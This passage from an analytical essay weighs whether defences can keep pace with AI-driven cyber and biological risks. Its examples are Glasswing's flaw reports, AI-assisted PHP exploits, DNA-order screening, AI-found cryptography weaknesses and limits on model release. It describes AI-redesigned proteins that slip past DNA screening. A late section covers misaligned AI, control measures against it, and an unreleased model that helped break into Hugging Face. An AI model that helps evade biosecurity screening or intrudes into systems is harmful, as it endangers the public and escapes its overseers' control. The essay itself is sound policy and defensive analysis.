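| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
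| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. Anthropic also had nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them.

Some of this backlog is harmless. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's lead maintainer found no vulnerability in 19 of the 34 reports he analysed. Others were duplicates. The number of repairs is also in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The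 ledger may lag behind the company's total, because Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until a disclosure period ends.

VulnCheck also linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it treats as evidence that the findings matter little. But a successful programme could produce the same figure, because defenders are supposed to find flaws before attackers use them.

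Anthropic says the main obstacle is the shortage of people to check reports and to write and install repairs. Some maintainers, who already receive many poor AI-generated reports, asked the company to slow down. Mozilla, which has its own engineers, repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The same model can therefore help a well-staffed company build a defence within weeks but give a volunteer project more reports than it can handle.

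### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. When a PHP program runs out of memory while building a piece of data, it jumps to a clean-up routine, which may treat the half-built data as complete. An attacker who sends the right requests can use this mistake to run any code on the server without a password.

The small team that maintains PHP had known about the vulnerability for two years but did not see it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Researchers at the security firm Calif then built working exploits in early August 2026, using OpenAI's models and their own expertise. The security company Wiz, which found the flaws independently with AI tools, told Help Net Security (*PHP2Shell*, 2026) that such an exploit had been at the limit of what human researchers could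 do.

The maintainers nearly finished the repair before attacks began. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that decoy servers at Amazon recorded attempted attacks four days before the official announcement. The technical details leaked on October 20, and the team released the repair on October 21, a day earlier than planned. The repair took about 11 weeks from the first exploit, and attackers needed slightly less time. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and millions soon afterwards.

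By late October, attackers had run code on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to favour them, but no one had reported mass damage. One security firm said it had confirmed several real incidents, while the PHP Foundation said on October 24 that it had seen none. Break-ins often become known only weeks or months later, so these early reports may understate the harm.

Other defences made up for the late repair. The internet company Cloudflare began blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. An attacker also needed to know which build of PHP a server was running.

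These measures help neglected systems least. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that 27% of PHP sites still use version 7 and 7.7% use version 5. The team later released a patch for version 7.4, but anyone running an older version has to upgrade. PHP also runs inside network equipment that nobody maintains, and some of that equipment will probably never be patched.

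This buffer came from keeping the flaws secret, not from any restriction on AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif used, had been generally available since July. Secrecy gets harder to maintain as more people search with similar tools, and at least three teams had found the flaws before the announcement.

### Screening DNA orders, and a trial with novices

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best place to stop a biological attack is where someone buys the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the buyer got instructions from a model, a textbook or a colleague. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

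Screening needs almost complete coverage. If suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, they may catch most careless buyers, but someone who knows which companies don't screen can order from them instead.

AI can also help a buyer get past the check. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA looked less like the originals. Some screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, a buyer who tried 20 versions would have a 46% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the rejected orders should attract attention first, if suppliers share information about them.

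Some evidence suggests that the physical work still stops most amateurs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The novices attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set, compared with 6.6% of those without. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed one because only about four people in the AI group and five in the other succeeded. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

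The trial used models from mid-2025. If frontier models have kept improving at their recent pace, they have since gained about 20 points on Epoch AI's index. The result suggests that defenders in 2025 had more time than the models' answers alone implied, but it is weak evidence about how much time they have now or about attackers with laboratory training.

### Cryptography: keeping a weakness secret while users switch

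In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies tried to create a buffer for much of the internet. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects online communication. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that governments had chosen as protection against quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

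Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July it published two attacks it had found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them helped researchers without putting anyone at risk. On November 30 Anthropic published work on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Outside reviewers found no practical threat and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

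The National Security Agency (NSA) called the secret discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The NSA and two other US bodies also said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the weaknesses are serious but take time to turn into an attack.

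It is hard to estimate how much time defenders have before the capability spreads. If the discoveries depended mainly on general ability, a Chinese laboratory might repeat them by the second half of 2027, given China's usual lag of six to nine months. It could happen sooner because knowing that a weakness exists may make the search easier, or later because the work needs expert mathematicians.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027, which would probably be in time. The US government brought its deadline forward this year from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain advises large organisations to finish by 2035. On the same estimate, the US and British dates would be years too late, so governments may have to protect their most sensitive systems first and accept some risk for the rest.

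Secrets that must last are even harder to protect. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in order to read them later. Cryptographers therefore use a stricter condition, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca. If the information must stay secret for S years, the defence is in time only if

D + S < L

with all three measured in years. If a hospital needs three years to change its systems and its records must stay private for 20, the old encryption has to remain secure for more than 23 years.

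Some of the work is already done. Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption protects 73% of the human traffic that reaches its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its old ones. Without the fear of quantum computers, defenders would have had to start that replacement from scratch in December.

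### Can defences keep up?

An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. But defenders can search their own systems first, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker's model would find half of them, with each flaw equally likely to be found. If defenders have already repaired 90, the attacker finds about five that still work. If they have repaired only 12, the same share as in Glasswing's reports, the attacker finds about 44.

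Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI tools for finding flaws to favour defenders, as fuzzers did. The comparison is fair for finding flaws but weaker for exploiting them. A fuzzer typically reports that a program has crashed, and a skilled person still has to turn the crash into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do that step itself. Epoch AI thinks that if everyone had Mythos Preview's abilities, organisations would have to install patches much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Defenders are worse off in biology, because a software patch can reach a million machines overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered.

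A separate difficulty is that some defences take years to deploy. The NSA's 2022 plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography allowed 13 years. Computers in power stations and telephone networks stay in service for decades, and some have cryptography built into the hardware that no update can change. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) therefore recommends that buyers require equipment whose cryptography they can replace. That shortens D for the next threat but does little for machines already installed. Operators can put a modern device in front of an old machine to filter its traffic, or disconnect the old machine, though disconnecting a hospital's systems causes some of the same disruption as an attack.

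Governments may also fail to fund defences, even when these would be ready in time, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Resilience needs legislators to provide money, many agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and small companies to act, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a restriction delays the danger by only months, so governments that skip the harder work will then face it with fewer defences.

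Some of this work would be cheap. The PHP Foundation maintains software used by most of the world's websites with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Project Glasswing's $100 million in credits pays for AI models, but the shortage is of people. The same sum would pay 500 engineers $200,000 each for a year.

Money would help less against a misaligned AI system, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and think that defences against criminals would also protect against it. They also argue that companies rarely give a system important powers before it has proved reliable in smaller tasks. Toner is much less confident, and excludes AI takeover from the argument for adaptation buffers.

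The buffer works against criminals because defenders get the stronger model first. If the danger is the strongest model itself, L is zero, as it was when an unreleased OpenAI model helped to break into Hugging Face. Defenders might also be relying on that model to write their repairs. Some defences don't have to be cleverer than the attacker, such as backups kept off any network, or a rule that a person must approve certain decisions. Bernardi and colleagues include such rules in their framework, along with ways to remove a harmful AI system from a position of authority. These would limit the damage from a system somewhat more capable than its overseers, but nobody knows whether they would hold against one far more capable.

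### How much restriction a buffer needs

If a developer published the weights of every frontier model on the day training finished, defenders would have no time to prepare before the model's capabilities spread. Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most people. In September OpenAI likewise said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Companies can restrict access voluntarily, but a competitor might not, and then only a government can preserve the delay.

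The earlier test shows how long the delay would have to be. If a defence takes D months, the capability would spread after L months without further restriction, and a forecast gives w months of warning, then a restriction has to add at least

D − L − w months.

A repair that takes two months needs no extra delay, because the ordinary lag is long enough. Without a forecast, the screening law described above would need 17 months of extra delay. A release rule in one country could not provide that, since foreign developers would catch up first. Governments would have to slow the frontier in several countries or accept that the defence will arrive late.

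Many supporters of resilience accept a short delay. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept voluntary checks before release. Restrictions also need to be paired with defences, because a government that holds back a capability for a year without preparing for it only postpones the harm.

The two approaches still conflict over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor count open release among the measures that build resilience, because it lets more people study and defend against AI and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. They admit that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to pursue it cautiously. Requiring developers to wait some months after a model's first use before publishing its weights might satisfy both sides when the risk is hacking. It wouldn't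 satisfy both if the model could help someone make a pathogen and the defence would take years to develop.

The two sides also disagree about dangerous research. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography. The companies appear to be continuing, and say that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their work gives defenders a warning, but it also creates knowledge that someone could steal. Stopping would be safer if no rival were close to the same result. Outsiders can't judge whether any rival is close, because the companies have not said when or how they made the discoveries.
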